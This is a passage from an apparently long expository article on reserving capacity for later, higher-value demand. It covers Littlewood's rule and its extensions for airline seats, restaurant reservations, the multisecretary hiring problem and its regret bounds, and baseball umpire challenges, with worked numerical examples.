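The tail of demand matters much less here than the tail of the offers does for the house seller. Every late passenger pays the same 250, so 300 of them are worth no more than just enough to fill the plane. At a fare ratio of 0.4, the reserve is 32.5 seats in the bell-curve example, 27.5 if demand follows an exponential distribution with the same mean, and 23.7 if it follows a Pareto distribution with the same mean and a tail exponent of 2. The Pareto reserve is the smallest because a few very large values account for much of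 the mean, so a typical flight has fewer late passengers. At very low fare ratios the order changes, but the Pareto reserve overtakes the exponential one only when the full fare is more than about 74 times the discount fare.

Airlines have to estimate the distribution of demand, and the estimated distribution is wider when they have little data. Gudavadze (2026), in *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, studies routes where most days have no premium passengers. A forecast based on one route's record alone can be exactly zero, which would mean keeping no seats for premium passengers. Gudavadze instead combines each route's record with the pattern across the network. If the forecast is m passengers, the variance is m + m²/A, where A grows with the number of past requests on the route. The m²/A term comes from uncertainty about the average.

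Suppose an airline forecasts two premium passengers, A is 2, and the fares are 150 and 1,000. If it treated the average as known, it would keep three seats, because the chance of a fourth premium passenger would be 14%, just under the fare ratio of 15%. Allowing for uncertainty in the average raises that chance to 19%, so the airline should keep four.

Past bookings also understate demand, because they leave out the passengers an airline turned away. An airline that reserves too few seats therefore sees only part of the evidence that it should reserve more, unless it corrects its records for those passengers.

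### Several fares

Peter Belobaba extended Littlewood's rule to any number of fares in his doctoral thesis, *Air travel demand and airline seat inventory management* (1987). His method is called EMSR, for expected marginal seat revenue. To decide how many seats to withhold from passengers paying the lowest fare, the airline applies Littlewood's rule to that fare paired with each higher fare in turn, then adds up the resulting reserves.

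Adding up the separate reserves ignores that high demand in one class can offset low demand in another. Suppose the 30 expected full-fare passengers belong to two independent groups that average 15 each, with a standard deviation of 7.1, and both groups pay 250. Total demand still has a standard deviation of 10, so the right reserve against a fare of 100 is 32.5 seats. EMSR reserves 16.8 seats for each group, or 33.6 in total. With four such groups it reserves 35.1, even though total demand and the fares are the same.

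EMSR can also keep too few seats. Suppose one of the two groups pays 250 and the other, which books first, pays 150. EMSR then keeps 16.8 seats for the 250 group and 11.9 for the 150 group, a total of 28.7, while the best total is about 30.8. EMSR's total is too low because its pairwise comparison between 100 and 150 does not count the chance that a seat the 150 group leaves empty will sell for 250.

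A later version, EMSRb, pools the demand of all the higher fares and applies Littlewood's rule once, using their average fare. This gives the exact answer in the equal-fare example. In the example with fares of 250 and 150, the average is 200, the ratio is 0.5, and the reserve is 30. McGill and van Ryzin report that airlines have widely adopted this version. They also cite evidence that the original EMSR works reasonably well for typical airline demand, and a 1995 proof by Robinson that it can perform arbitrarily badly for other distributions.

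Brumelle and McGill derived the exact reserves in 1993 and proved that, under the standard assumptions, no policy, including one that adjusts as bookings arrive, can beat reserves fixed in advance. Under those assumptions, discount passengers all book first and their demand is independent of later demand, so early bookings give no information about late ones. If the fares arrive in a mixed order, recalculating the cutoff after each arrival can help. However, simulations by Mayer in 1976 suggested that an airline applying Littlewood's rule several times before departure could do as well as with a more complex model. *Online Selection with Disappearing Types* (2026) drops the assumption about order. Its policies reserve seats for demand expected after a chosen moment, and the reserve equals Littlewood's when that moment is the last discount booking.

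### What airlines gained

Belobaba surveyed airlines in the 1980s and found that they allocated seats by ad hoc methods that relied heavily on staff judgment. Western Airlines installed a system based on EMSR in early 1987 and tested it on a sample of actual flights. In *Application of a Probabilistic Decision Model to Airline Seat Inventory Control* (1989), Belobaba reported a significant rise in revenue compared with flights managed by hand. According to his thesis, the automated flights also carried more passengers at a lower average fare, which suggests that the staff had been keeping too many seats for full-fare passengers.

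*Yield Management at American Airlines* (1992) reports much larger sums, with the airline estimating a benefit of $1.4 billion over three years and forecasting more than $500 million a year after that. Those figures include overbooking and the management of connecting traffic as well as discount seats, so only part of the benefit comes from Littlewood's rule and its extensions. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture material gives an undated figure of $300 million a year for Delta. The Western test is smaller, but it is better evidence of the effect of the reserves themselves because it compared flights with and without automatic booking limits.

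### A seller with no forecast

Littlewood's rule requires a forecast of full-fare demand. Ball and Queyranne (2009), in *Toward Robust Revenue Management*, asked how much revenue an airline can guarantee without one. They measured a policy by its competitive ratio, the share of the best possible revenue in hindsight that it earns on the worst possible sequence of customers. If the discount fare is r times the full fare, the best policy sells at most 1/(2 − r) of the seats at a discount, and its competitive ratio is also 1/(2 − r).

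The guarantee comes from balancing the risk of selling too many seats at a discount against the risk of leaving reserved seats empty. Let the full fare be 1, the discount fare r, and b the largest share of seats the airline will sell at a discount. Suppose enough discount passengers to fill the plane arrive first.

- If no full-fare passengers follow, the airline earns b·r per seat. It could have earned r, so it gets a share b of the hindsight optimum.
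- If a planeload of full-fare passengers follows, the airline earns b·r + (1 − b) per seat, when it could have earned 1.

A larger b improves the first result and worsens the second. They are equal when b = b·r + 1 − b, so b = 1/(2 − r).

No other sequence of customers is worse for the airline than these two cases. If it turns away a full-fare passenger, it has filled the plane and sold at least a share 1 − b of the seats at full fare, so it earns at least as much as in the second case. If it turns away only discount passengers, each full-fare passenger it serves brings it closer to the hindsight optimum than in the first case. Adjusting the limit along the way cannot raise the airline's guarantee, because the airline cannot tell the two cases apart until the last discount passenger has booked.

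At fares of 100 and 250, the airline reserves 37.5% of its seats for late passengers and always earns at least 62.5% of what it could have earned had it known demand in advance. As the discount fare approaches zero, this guarantee falls to one half. *Single-Leg Revenue Management with Advice* (Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar, 2022) gives the formula for more than two fares. The guarantee is 1 divided by the sum of 1 − (next lower fare / fare) over all the fares, with the term for the lowest fare equal to 1. Fares of 100, 200, 400 and 800 give 1/(1 + ½ + ½ + ½), or 40%. *On Policies for Single-leg Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* (Ma, Simchi-Levi and Teo) describes the guarantee as tight, meaning that no policy can improve on it.

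Unlike Littlewood's reserve, this one grows with the number of seats on the plane. On the 100-seat flight it is 37.5 seats, and the airline's average revenue is less than 1% below the best possible. On a 200-seat flight with the same full-fare demand, it is 75 seats. The airline then averages 20,000, no more than it would earn by selling every seat at a discount. Under Littlewood's rule it would average about 23,530.

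### Forecasts that may be wrong

Even rough knowledge of demand makes the guarantee much stronger. *Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* (2008) studies a seller who knows only the lowest and highest possible demand for each fare. Suppose the 100-seat airline knows it will have between 20 and 40 full-fare passengers and plenty of discount passengers. Reserving 31 seats then earns at least 91.5% of the hindsight optimum, compared with 62.5% when the airline knows nothing about demand. Balseiro and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds if demand falls outside the limits.

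One method starts from a forecast that may be completely wrong, such as one from a machine-learning system. The airline chooses what share of the hindsight optimum, the most it could have earned had it known demand in advance, it wants guaranteed however wrong the forecast is. Within that guarantee, the method earns as much as possible if the forecast is right. Suppose the forecast for the 100-seat flight is 10 full-fare passengers and many discount ones.

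| Reserve | Share of the hindsight optimum if the forecast is right | Share guaranteed whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 46% |
| 25 | 87% | 55% |
| 37.5 | 76% | 62.5% |

With several fares, the best policy may have to switch to a new set of reserves partway through the booking period. It can then refuse one customer and later accept another at the same fare, which airlines usually want to avoid. In simulations, Balseiro and colleagues found that fixed reserves did as well as switching for most forecasts.

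*Online Resource Allocation with Convex-set Machine-Learned Advice* (Golrezaei, Jaillet and Zhou, 2026) replaces the single forecast with a range of plausible demands. The range can include links between demand at different fares. For instance, if the airline expects between 120 and 150 passengers in total, each discount passenger lowers the number of full-fare passengers it can still expect, so it can reduce its reserve as discount bookings come in. In simulations with forecasts from small samples, methods using a single forecast had average results up to 14% lower, and worst-case results up to 40% lower, than the method using a range.

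### Customers who anticipate the reserve

All these rules assume that the number of seats held back doesn't affect late demand. In *Saving Seats for Strategic Customers*, Çil and Lariviere study a restaurant where it does. Some customers reserve a table in advance, while others walk in, spend more, and must pay for the trip before they know whether there is a table. Customers can see how many seats the restaurant holds back, and a walk-in customer makes the trip only if the chance of a seat is at least T/V, where T is the cost of the trip and V is the value of the meal.

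When the restaurant holds back only a few seats, enough walk-in customers stay home that those who come have a T/V chance of a seat. If the restaurant doubles the reserve, twice as many come, and they fill the same share of the reserved seats on average. Under Littlewood's rule, the first reserved seat is almost certain to sell and each further one is less likely to. Here, every reserved seat earns the same average amount until the reserve is large enough that all the walk-in customers come. If that amount is more than an advance customer spends, the restaurant should reserve enough seats to bring them all in. Otherwise it should reserve none.

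Çil and Lariviere give an example of a restaurant with 80 seats and up to 100 walk-in customers. Each walk-in is worth 1 to the restaurant, and each advance customer is worth 0.9. Littlewood's rule would keep about 32 seats for walk-ins.

| Cost of the trip, as a share of the meal's value | Best reserve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35 |
| 70% | 51 |
| 85% | 0 |

At 85%, attracting every walk-in customer would take a reserve of 66 seats, of which only 85% would fill on average. Because an advance customer is certain and worth 0.9, the restaurant earns more by giving all its seats to reservations, which brings in 72. A manager who kept Littlewood's 32 seats would expect to earn 74 but would get only 70.5, because too few walk-in customers would come.

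The all-or-nothing result depends on assuming that walk-in customers are alike and advance demand is certain. When Çil and Lariviere let customers value the meal differently, the best reserve in one 90-seat example was about 11 seats, compared with 27 under Littlewood's rule. The model fits restaurants and hairdressers better than airlines because it assumes that prices are the same whenever customers ask for service. It would apply to any seller whose late customers must spend time or money to find out whether a unit is left.

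### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments on Littlewood's problem, reviewed in *Mental Accounting in Allocating Capacity* (Li and Liu, 2025), show that people often keep the wrong number of seats. Bearden and colleagues (2008) had participants sell a fixed stock over a season by accepting or refusing price offers, and found that they accepted some offers they should have refused and refused some they should have accepted. Cesaret (2015) found that participants accepted too many low-paying customers when low- and high-paying customers arrived in mixed order. Bendoly (2011) measured physiological signs of stress and found that stress and errors rose when participants had many units left near the end or several tasks to do at once.

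Kocabıyıkoğlu and colleagues tested the two-fare problem and found that participants valued money from early and late customers differently. They described this bias with a factor η that multiplies the value of future revenue, so a person keeps too many seats if η is above 1 and too few if it is below 1. Average estimates of η ranged from 1.43 to 2.4 for participants who overvalued future revenue and from 0.59 to 0.9 for those who undervalued it. With fares of 100 and 250 and the demand used above, the best reserve is 32.5 seats, while the first range gives reserves of 36 to 40 seats and the second gives 25 to 31. Even the most extreme of these reserves would lower the 100-seat flight's revenue by less than 2%.

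The estimates describe how far people stray from the best reserve better than they explain why. In another experiment, Kocabıyıkoğlu and colleagues gave participants the two-fare problem and the newsvendor problem, which have the same mathematical solution. Participants behaved differently in the two. A stable tendency to overvalue or undervalue the future would not produce that difference by itself, so how the problem is described must matter too. Laboratory participants also have little experience with the task, whereas players who challenge umpires face a similar choice repeatedly in real matches.

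## Filling several posts from a stream of applicants

In Littlewood's problem there are only two prices, and the low payers come first. When a firm hires from a stream of applicants, people of every quality arrive in mixed order, and the firm must hire or refuse each one before meeting the next. Suppose it has k posts, expects n applicants, and knows the distribution that their values come from. It wants to maximize the expected total value of the people it hires. Operations researchers call this the multisecretary problem. With one post it is the house seller's problem, except that the firm may leave the post empty, though it gains nothing by doing so if every applicant has positive value.

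### What an open post is worth

Let J(s, c) be the highest total the firm can expect from s applicants when it has c posts open. Now suppose s applicants are left, counting the one at interview, whose value is X. If the firm hires this person, it gains X and expects a further J(s − 1, c − 1) from the rest. If it refuses, it expects J(s − 1, c). It should therefore hire if

X ≥ J(s − 1, c) − J(s − 1, c − 1).

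The right-hand side is the marginal value of capacity, here the value of keeping the post open for later applicants. Zhang (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates*, writes the recursion in the same form as the house seller's, in which one more applicant raises the expected total by the average excess of an applicant's value over the cutoff.

With three applicants, two posts and values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the cutoff for the first applicant is 0.375. With one post it would be 0.625. The earlier holder of two units had the same cutoff as in the two-post case, 37.5 on a scale of 0 to 100.

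Refusing the first applicant and hiring the other two would yield 1 on average. The first applicant exceeds the 0.375 cutoff by 0.195 on average, counting those below it as zero, so the cutoff policy averages 1.195. A spend-as-you-go policy, which hires the first two applicants, averages 1. The best two of three applicants average 0.75 and 0.5, so the hindsight optimum is 1.25. The cutoffs recover 78% of the difference between the spend-as-you-go policy and the hindsight optimum.

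Repeating the calculation gives the cutoffs for longer streams.

| Applicants still to come after this one | 1 post open | 2 posts | 3 posts | 5 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.500 | 0.305 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.634 | 0.500 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.861 | 0.775 | 0.694 | 0.539 |

For every distribution, the cutoff falls along each row and rises down each column. We can see why by comparing two firms that face the same s applicants, one with c posts and one with c − 1. D(s, c) is the difference between their expected values, which is the value of the extra post. The firm with fewer posts is choosier, so either both firms hire the next applicant, only the firm with c posts does, or neither does.

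- Both firms refuse. The extra post is then worth D(s − 1, c).
- Both firms hire. Each has one post fewer, and the extra post is worth D(s − 1, c − 1).
- Only the firm with the extra post hires. The two firms then have the same number of posts, and the extra post has earned exactly X.

In every case, the extra post adds the middle value of X, D(s − 1, c) and D(s − 1, c − 1), so D(s, c) is the average of that middle value over X. For two posts and three applicants, D(3, 2) is the average of the middle value of X, 0.375 and 0.625, which is 0.5.

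An average of middle numbers is at least the lower of the two fixed ones, so D(s, c) ≥ D(s − 1, c), and a longer horizon raises the cutoff. The average is also at most the higher one, so D(s, c + 1) ≤ D(s − 1, c) ≤ D(s, c), and an extra post lowers the cutoff.

*A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi, 2019) traces these cutoffs to the sequential assignment problem, which Derman, Lieberman and Ross solved in 1972. A manager has n workers of different skill and must give each arriving job to one of them. The reward is the worker's skill times the job's value. The best policy divides the range of job values into intervals, one per worker, and the boundaries do not depend on the workers' skills. The hiring problem is the case in which k workers have skill 1 and the rest have skill 0.

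### The quantile approximation

A firm with 300 posts and 3,000 applicants need not work through the recursion. To hire at the rate that will just fill its posts, it can set its cutoff at the value that one applicant in ten exceeds. In general, with c posts open and s applicants left, the cutoff is the value exceeded by a share c/s of applicants. The cutoff is adaptive because the firm recalculates it after each interview.

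With three applicants and two posts, this cutoff is 0.333, compared with the best cutoff of 0.375, and the expected total value of the two hires is 1.194 instead of 1.195. With eleven applicants left, this cutoff is 0.909 for one post, compared with the best cutoff of 0.861, and 0.545 for five posts, compared with 0.539.

The approximation also shows when the tail of the distribution matters. The table gives the cutoff for three distributions, each with an average of 1.

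| Posts per applicant | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 15.8 |

A firm that hires one applicant in ten should set its lowest cutoff when values have the fat-tailed Pareto distribution. As with airline reserves, the Pareto cutoff overtakes the exponential cutoff only beyond a ratio of about 74 to 1, here 74 applicants per post. At 1,000 applicants per post, it is more than twice as high. The tail matters when units are very scarce relative to the chances to use them, but hardly matters for a firm that hires half its applicants.

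Even when applicants are plentiful, a firm loses less to a fat tail if it has several posts to fill. Kong and Murthy (2026), in *Multiunit I.I.D. Prophet Inequalities via Extreme Value Asymptotics*, fix the number of posts, let the number of applicants grow without limit, and calculate the share of the hindsight optimum that a firm can gain. As with a single house, the share stays below 100% only when the tail is fat, whether the firm uses the quantile cutoff or the best cutoffs. The table gives the lowest share over all exponents above 1.

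| Posts | Best cutoffs | Quantile cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.6% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 92.1% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 95.3% | 90.9% |
| 50 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| 200 | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The quantile column follows k/(k + 1) until k is large. A firm using the quantile cutoff hires each applicant with probability c/s, so every set of k places in the queue is equally likely to be the set it hires. On average, it therefore fills its last post a fraction k/(k + 1) of the way through the queue. When the exponent is close to 1, one applicant accounts for nearly all of the total value. The firm will recognise that applicant but can hire them only if a post is still open when they arrive, which has probability k/(k + 1).

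The best policy protects against this by starting with a higher cutoff, which Kong and Murthy's recursion gives for any exponent. With an exponent of 2 and a very long queue, an average of 0.5 applicants will exceed the best opening cutoff if the firm has one post, 1.3 if it has two, 4.1 if it has five and 8.9 if it has ten. The quantile cutoff would let through an average of 1, 2, 5 and 10, which makes it 29% too low with one post and 6% too low with ten.

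Kong and Murthy also calculate how many more applicants the firm would need to make up for not knowing the future. At an exponent of 2, it would need 57% more with one post and 10% more with ten. They warn that, with a fat tail, the quantile cutoff's absolute loss compared with the best cutoff grows without limit as the number of applicants per post rises, even though it is a small share of the total. At an exponent of 2, four times as many applicants per post doubles this loss.

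### Plans fixed in advance

A firm could also set its hiring plan at the start and follow it whatever happens. Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, measure the loss from doing this when applicants come in a finite number of grades. Their fixed plans are more flexible than a single cutoff because they may treat the hundredth applicant differently from the first, but they may not respond to how many people the firm has hired so far.

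Suppose three grades, worth 1, 2 and 3, are equally common, and the firm has 5,000 posts for 10,000 applicants. The natural plan is to hire every 3, toss a coin for each 2, and refuse every 1. This selects half the applicants on average, but the number selected varies like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 50. There is a 16% chance that the posts run out with at least 100 applicants still to come, about a third of whom will be 3s. In other cases the firm ends with posts unfilled. The plan gains about 13,280 on average, and the hindsight optimum is about 13,333, so its regret is about 53.

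That is only 0.4% of the total, but it grows with the square root of the number of applicants, to about 530 for a million. Arlotto and Gurvich prove that no fixed plan can avoid this growth when the firm has clearly more posts than top-grade applicants and clearly fewer than would force it to hire the lowest grade. Outside that range a fixed plan can do well. A firm with 3,000 posts in this example can hire only 3s until it is full, since about 3,333 will apply.

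An adaptive policy removes the growth. Arlotto and Gurvich's version depends only on the ratio of open posts to applicants left. In the example, the firm hires only 3s while the ratio is below 1/2, hires 2s and 3s while it is between 1/2 and 5/6, and hires everyone above that. If the ratio slips below 1/2, the firm hires a third of applicants, a smaller share than the ratio, so the ratio rises again. If it rises above 1/2, the firm hires two thirds and the ratio falls. The posts last almost to the end, and the firm hires nearly every 3.

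Regret then has an upper limit that does not depend on the number of applicants or posts, because someone who saw the whole queue in advance would also hire all the 3s and fill the remaining posts with 2s. A firm that refuses a 2 today can hire an identical one tomorrow. It loses something only if it ends up refusing a 3 or hiring a 1, and with many applicants left, the chance that the ratio drifts far enough to cause either mistake is exponentially small.

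The limit does depend on how common the grades are. The middle grade is a buffer that absorbs errors in the number of people hired, and the buffer is smaller when that grade is rarer. In an example that Arlotto and Gurvich credit to Kleinberg, the regret grows in inverse proportion to the frequency of the middle grade.

### When no two applicants are alike

If values can be any number between 0 and 1, the firm will never see another applicant with the same value as one it refused. *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations* (Bray, 2020) shows that regret then grows with the number of applicants, n, but very slowly. If values are uniformly distributed, a firm that uses the quantile cutoff has a regret of at most ln(n + 1)/8. With one post for every two applicants, every policy has a regret of at least about ln(n)/16 − 1/4.

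In Bray's proof, the firm's total regret is the expected sum of the losses from its mistakes, taken one applicant at a time. With c posts open, hiring someone is a mistake if at least c of the people still to come turn out to be better, and refusing someone is a mistake if fewer than c do. The loss from a mistake is the difference in value between this person and the c-th best of those to come.

With s applicants left, the c-th best value varies randomly by about 1/√s. The firm can therefore make a mistake only about an applicant whose value lies in a band of about that width around the cutoff. The chance of this is about 1/√s, and the mistake loses at most about 1/√s in value. The expected loss per applicant is the product, 1/s, and adding this over all n applicants gives a total that grows like log n. The number of mistakes grows like √n, but the loss from each one shrinks at the same rate.

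Suppose the firm has 5,000 posts and 10,000 applicants, with values uniform between 0 and 1. The best fixed cutoff is 0.498, slightly below the median of 0.5, and its regret is about 13.5 out of a total of 3,750. The quantile cutoff, recalculated after each applicant, has a regret of at most 1.15. With a hundred times as many applicants and posts, regret is about 136 for the best fixed cutoff and at most 1.73 for the quantile cutoff.

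The logarithmic rate is older than the hiring version of the problem. According to Jiang and Zhang's *Online Resource Allocation with Stochastic Resource Consumption* (2020), Marchetti-Spaccamela and Vercellis came within a factor of √(log T) of this rate in 1995 for a knapsack problem with T items whose rewards and sizes are both uniformly distributed. Lueker removed the extra factor in 1998 and showed that the order of growth could not be improved.

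### Few applicants near the cutoff

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2022), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, prove that hiring can be harder when most applicants are clearly strong or clearly weak. Regret grows much faster if the best cutoff falls where applicants are rare.

Suppose the firm again has 5,000 posts for 10,000 applicants, but the density of values falls steadily to zero at 0.5 and rises again on the other side. The number of applicants above 0.5 varies by about 50 either way. If there are 50 too many, someone who sees the whole queue must raise the cutoff enough to exclude them, which takes a rise of 0.05, compared with 0.005 when values are uniform. The firm does not know until late whether the count will be high or low, so it risks misjudging about 50 people under either distribution. Each mistake can lose up to 0.05 in value when applicants are rare around 0.5, compared with up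 to 0.005 when values are uniform.

The product of the two numbers explains how regret grows. For uniform values it is 50 × 0.005 = 0.25, and with a million applicants it is 500 × 0.0005, which is 0.25 again. The same loss recurs each time the number of applicants left halves, and the number of halvings grows like the logarithm. When applicants are rare near 0.5, the product rises from 2.5 to about 8. In general, if the share of applicants within a small distance ε of the cutoff is proportional to ε^(1 + β), Besbes and colleagues show that regret in the worst case grows at least like

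T^(1/2 − 1/(2(1 + β))),

where T is the number of applicants, and that a suitable policy matches this apart from logarithmic factors. Uniform values have β = 0 and an exponent of 0. The example has β = 1 and an exponent of 1/4. As β grows, the exponent approaches 1/2, the rate for fixed plans.

A firm with a salary budget instead of a fixed number of posts can run into the same difficulty even when the distribution has no obvious dip. Zhang's *Online Resource Allocation with Continuous Random Consumption* (2026) compares two cases in which pay varies uniformly between 1 and 2 and the budget is just enough, on average, to hire everyone. In the first, an applicant's value is also uniform between 1 and 2 and independent of pay, and regret grows like T^(1/4). In the second, value per unit of pay is uniform and independent of pay, and regret grows no faster than (log T)². In both cases the cutoff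 is at the lowest ratio of value to pay. Very few applicants are near it in the first case, because they must be both among the least valuable and among the most expensive.

### Two separate ranges

The quantile cutoff causes a different problem when the distribution has a gap. Suppose half of the applicants have values between 0 and 0.25 and the other half between 0.75 and 1. The firm starts with one post for every two applicants. At some point it has 2,500 applicants left and 1,275 posts, slightly more than half. The quantile cutoff is then 0.245, so the firm would hire someone worth 0.248.

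This is a poor bet. About 1,250 of the remaining applicants will come from the upper range, with a standard deviation of 25, so there is a 16% chance that they will outnumber the posts. If they do, the firm will have to refuse someone worth at least 0.75 because it has already filled this post, and it will lose more than 0.5. Otherwise, hiring the applicant gains it only a few thousandths. A little later the ratio may fall below one half, and the quantile cutoff will then jump to just above 0.75. Besbes and colleagues show that regret can grow like √T if the firm follows these jumps.

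Their remedy is to keep the cutoff inside the gap whenever the quantile cutoff is near the gap's edge. The firm hires everyone from the upper range and nobody from the lower one until the imbalance between posts and upper-range applicants is too large to be due to chance. Arlotto and Gurvich's policy for grades is similarly cautious, because its thresholds lie halfway between the points where the quantile cutoff would jump.

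With this remedy, regret grows no faster than (log T)². Zhang's *Tight Lower Bounds* proved in July 2026 that no policy can achieve slower growth when a distribution consists of two separate uniform ranges and the number of posts matches the expected number of upper-range applicants.

The extra logarithm arises because the firm cannot correct an imbalance by moving its cutoff within the gap. When values fill the whole range, a firm with too many posts lowers its cutoff a little and hires a few more people. In the gap there is nobody to hire, so the imbalance drifts at random. With s applicants left, chance alone produces an imbalance of about √s, but a wrong move across the gap loses so much that the firm should wait until the imbalance is about √(s · log s) before crossing it. By then, someone who could see the future might already have hired people within about √(log s / s) of the edge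 of the gap. The chance of meeting such a person times the loss from missing them is about (log s)/s per applicant, instead of 1/s, and these losses add up to the order of (log T)².

Zhang proves the lower bound without examining policies one by one. Subtracting the firm's expected total from the hindsight total at every combination of applicants and posts gives a recursion for regret. Zhang relaxes this recursion to an inequality and shows that any formula satisfying it, with the right values at the boundaries, lies below the true regret everywhere. The proof then needs only one such formula that grows like (log T)².

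The growth rates compare as follows.

| Situation | Regret grows like | Factor from 10,000 to a million applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many grades, adaptive cutoff | a constant | 1 |
| Uniform values, adaptive cutoff | log T | 1.5 |
| Two separate ranges, adaptive cutoff | (log T)² | 2.25 |
| Density falling to zero at the cutoff, adaptive cutoff | T^(1/4) | 3.2 |
| Fixed cutoff | √T | 10 |

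These are growth rates, not amounts. With equal constants, (log T)² would be larger than √T up to about 5,500 applicants. A firm with 200 applicants learns little from the order of growth and can quickly calculate the exact cutoffs.

### Cutoffs from simulated futures and from past records

The remedy for gaps requires the firm to know where they are. Besbes and colleagues also propose a method that does not, called RAMS ("Repeatedly Act using Multiple Simulations"). For each applicant, the firm simulates many possible queues of future applicants. For each queue, it calculates the best total it could reach in hindsight if it hired the present applicant, and the best total if it did not. It then chooses the action with the higher average. With c posts open, the cutoff is therefore the average value of the c-th best future applicant across the simulations.

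For uniform values this average is exactly the quantile cutoff, but in the example with the gap it is not. There, the c-th best future applicant is worth just above 0.75 in 16% of the simulated queues and just below 0.25 in the rest, so the average is about 0.33. That lies inside the gap, so the firm refuses the applicant worth 0.248 even though it was not told about the gap. Besbes and colleagues prove that the method's regret grows no faster than that of their special policy for gaps. With a single post, the cutoff is too high because it assumes that the firm will recognise the best future applicant when they appear.

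Simulation still needs a source of realistic applicants. In *Non-Stationary Online Resource Allocation*, Feng, Jiang and Wang (2026) ask how little data is enough when the mix of applicants changes unpredictably from one period to the next. They give the firm one past observation for each period, such as one applicant from the same week last year. Applicants belong to a limited number of types, and each applicant of a given type uses the same amount of the resource. From these observations, the firm estimates how many applicants of each type will come, chooses what share of each type to accept, and turns that share into a cutoff for the type.

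If the past observations include the applicants' values, fixed cutoffs for each type keep regret to the order of √T, apart from logarithmic factors. If they include only the types, the firm must learn the values during hiring. Feng and colleagues show that it can then keep regret to the order of (log T)³ by repeatedly recalculating its targets, provided every type has some minimum chance of appearing in each period. With equal constants, (log T)³ falls below √T only after about 25 million periods, so the result is more useful as proof that regret can grow slowly than as a reason to prefer one method for an ordinary hiring season.

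Without the minimum chance, Feng and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to T. For example, a firm might meet only accountants until June and only engineers afterwards. It knows from last year's record that engineers will come, but not how good they will be. It must decide by June how many posts to keep for them, and nothing it sees before then helps it decide. It loses heavily if it keeps half its posts and the engineers turn out to be poor, or if it keeps none and they turn out to be excellent.

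A firm with no past record can still learn from the queue if applicants arrive in random order. *Additively Competitive Secretaries* (Mahdian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm that knows only that values lie between 0 and 1. For one post, the paper gives a rule with a regret of at most 0.19, compared with the 0.11 possible when the firm knows the distribution. The firm hires an applicant only if that person is above a cutoff, which falls over time, and is the best so far.

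Mahdian and colleagues show that the lowest regret the firm can guarantee when filling k posts is of the order of √k. After half the queue, the firm has seen about half of the k best applicants, give or take a number of the order of √k. Its estimate of the right cutoff is therefore off by about that many people, and each can add up to 1 to the regret. The regret per post shrinks as k grows, and is about a tenth as large with 400 posts as with four.

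## Challenges to umpires in baseball and tennis

A player who challenges an umpire's call loses the challenge only if the umpire was right, whereas an employer who hires someone always fills a post. Major League Baseball introduced a rule of this kind for the 2026 season, after announcing it in September 2025 (MLB, 2025). The league tracks every pitch, including those nobody challenged, so researchers can compare players' decisions with a calculated cutoff.

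In baseball, a pitcher throws to a batter, who may swing or let the pitch pass. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it crossed the strike zone (an area above home plate that depends on the batter's height) and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. A team bats until it has three outs. A game normally has nine innings, and each team bats once in each.

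Each baseball team starts with two challenges. The batter can challenge a strike, and the pitcher or catcher can challenge a ball. They must do so immediately, and a tracking system then settles the call. According to Baseball-Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, a team loses a challenge only if it fails. If the game is tied after nine innings, a team with none left gets one for each extra inning.

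### The break-even probability

Let q be the chance that the tracking system will overturn the call, and G the value of the correction in runs, the points of baseball. Let L be the marginal value of capacity, the runs a team can expect to lose later if it has one challenge fewer. A player who lets the call stand gains nothing and keeps the challenge. A player who challenges gains G with probability q and costs the team L with probability 1 − q. Challenging is therefore worthwhile if

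qG > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L/(G + L).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even probability, which depends only on the ratio of G to L. If G and L are equal, the player needs a 50% chance of success. If the correction is worth nine times as much as the challenge, a 10% chance is enough.

Equivalently, a player should challenge only if the gain is at least L(1 − q)/q. This cutoff is L when the player is 50% sure and L/9 when the player is 90% sure. Players keep a challenge that succeeds, so a player who is certain the umpire was wrong should challenge however small the gain, and the limit on challenges matters only because players cannot be sure what they saw.

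*Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to the 2026 season. It calculates G from a table, estimated from the previous three seasons, of the runs a team can expect to score in the rest of its turn at bat. The table has 288 entries, one for each combination of runners on base, outs, and balls and strikes. G is the difference between the entry that follows a ball and the entry that follows a strike, plus any run that scores immediately.

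Two calls from first innings illustrate the rule, each with two outs and two challenges left. Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals had three balls and two strikes, with runners on first and second. The umpire called a third strike, which ended the inning. Tracking data put the pitch 2.43 inches outside the zone, but Marte did not challenge. Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds challenged a strike on the first pitch he saw, with nobody on base, and won.

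| | Marte | Lowe |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a correction (G), in runs | 0.782 | 0.032 |
| Cost of losing a challenge (L), in runs | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Break-even probability | 10.3% | 72.6% |

Marte could not have been sure that the umpire was wrong, because batters see the ball's path imprecisely and most called strikes are correct. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimate that a batter in his position who thought the pitch had missed by 2.43 inches should have put the chance of an overturn at 39%. Even so, a challenge would have been worth about 0.25 runs on average, after allowing for the risk of losing it.

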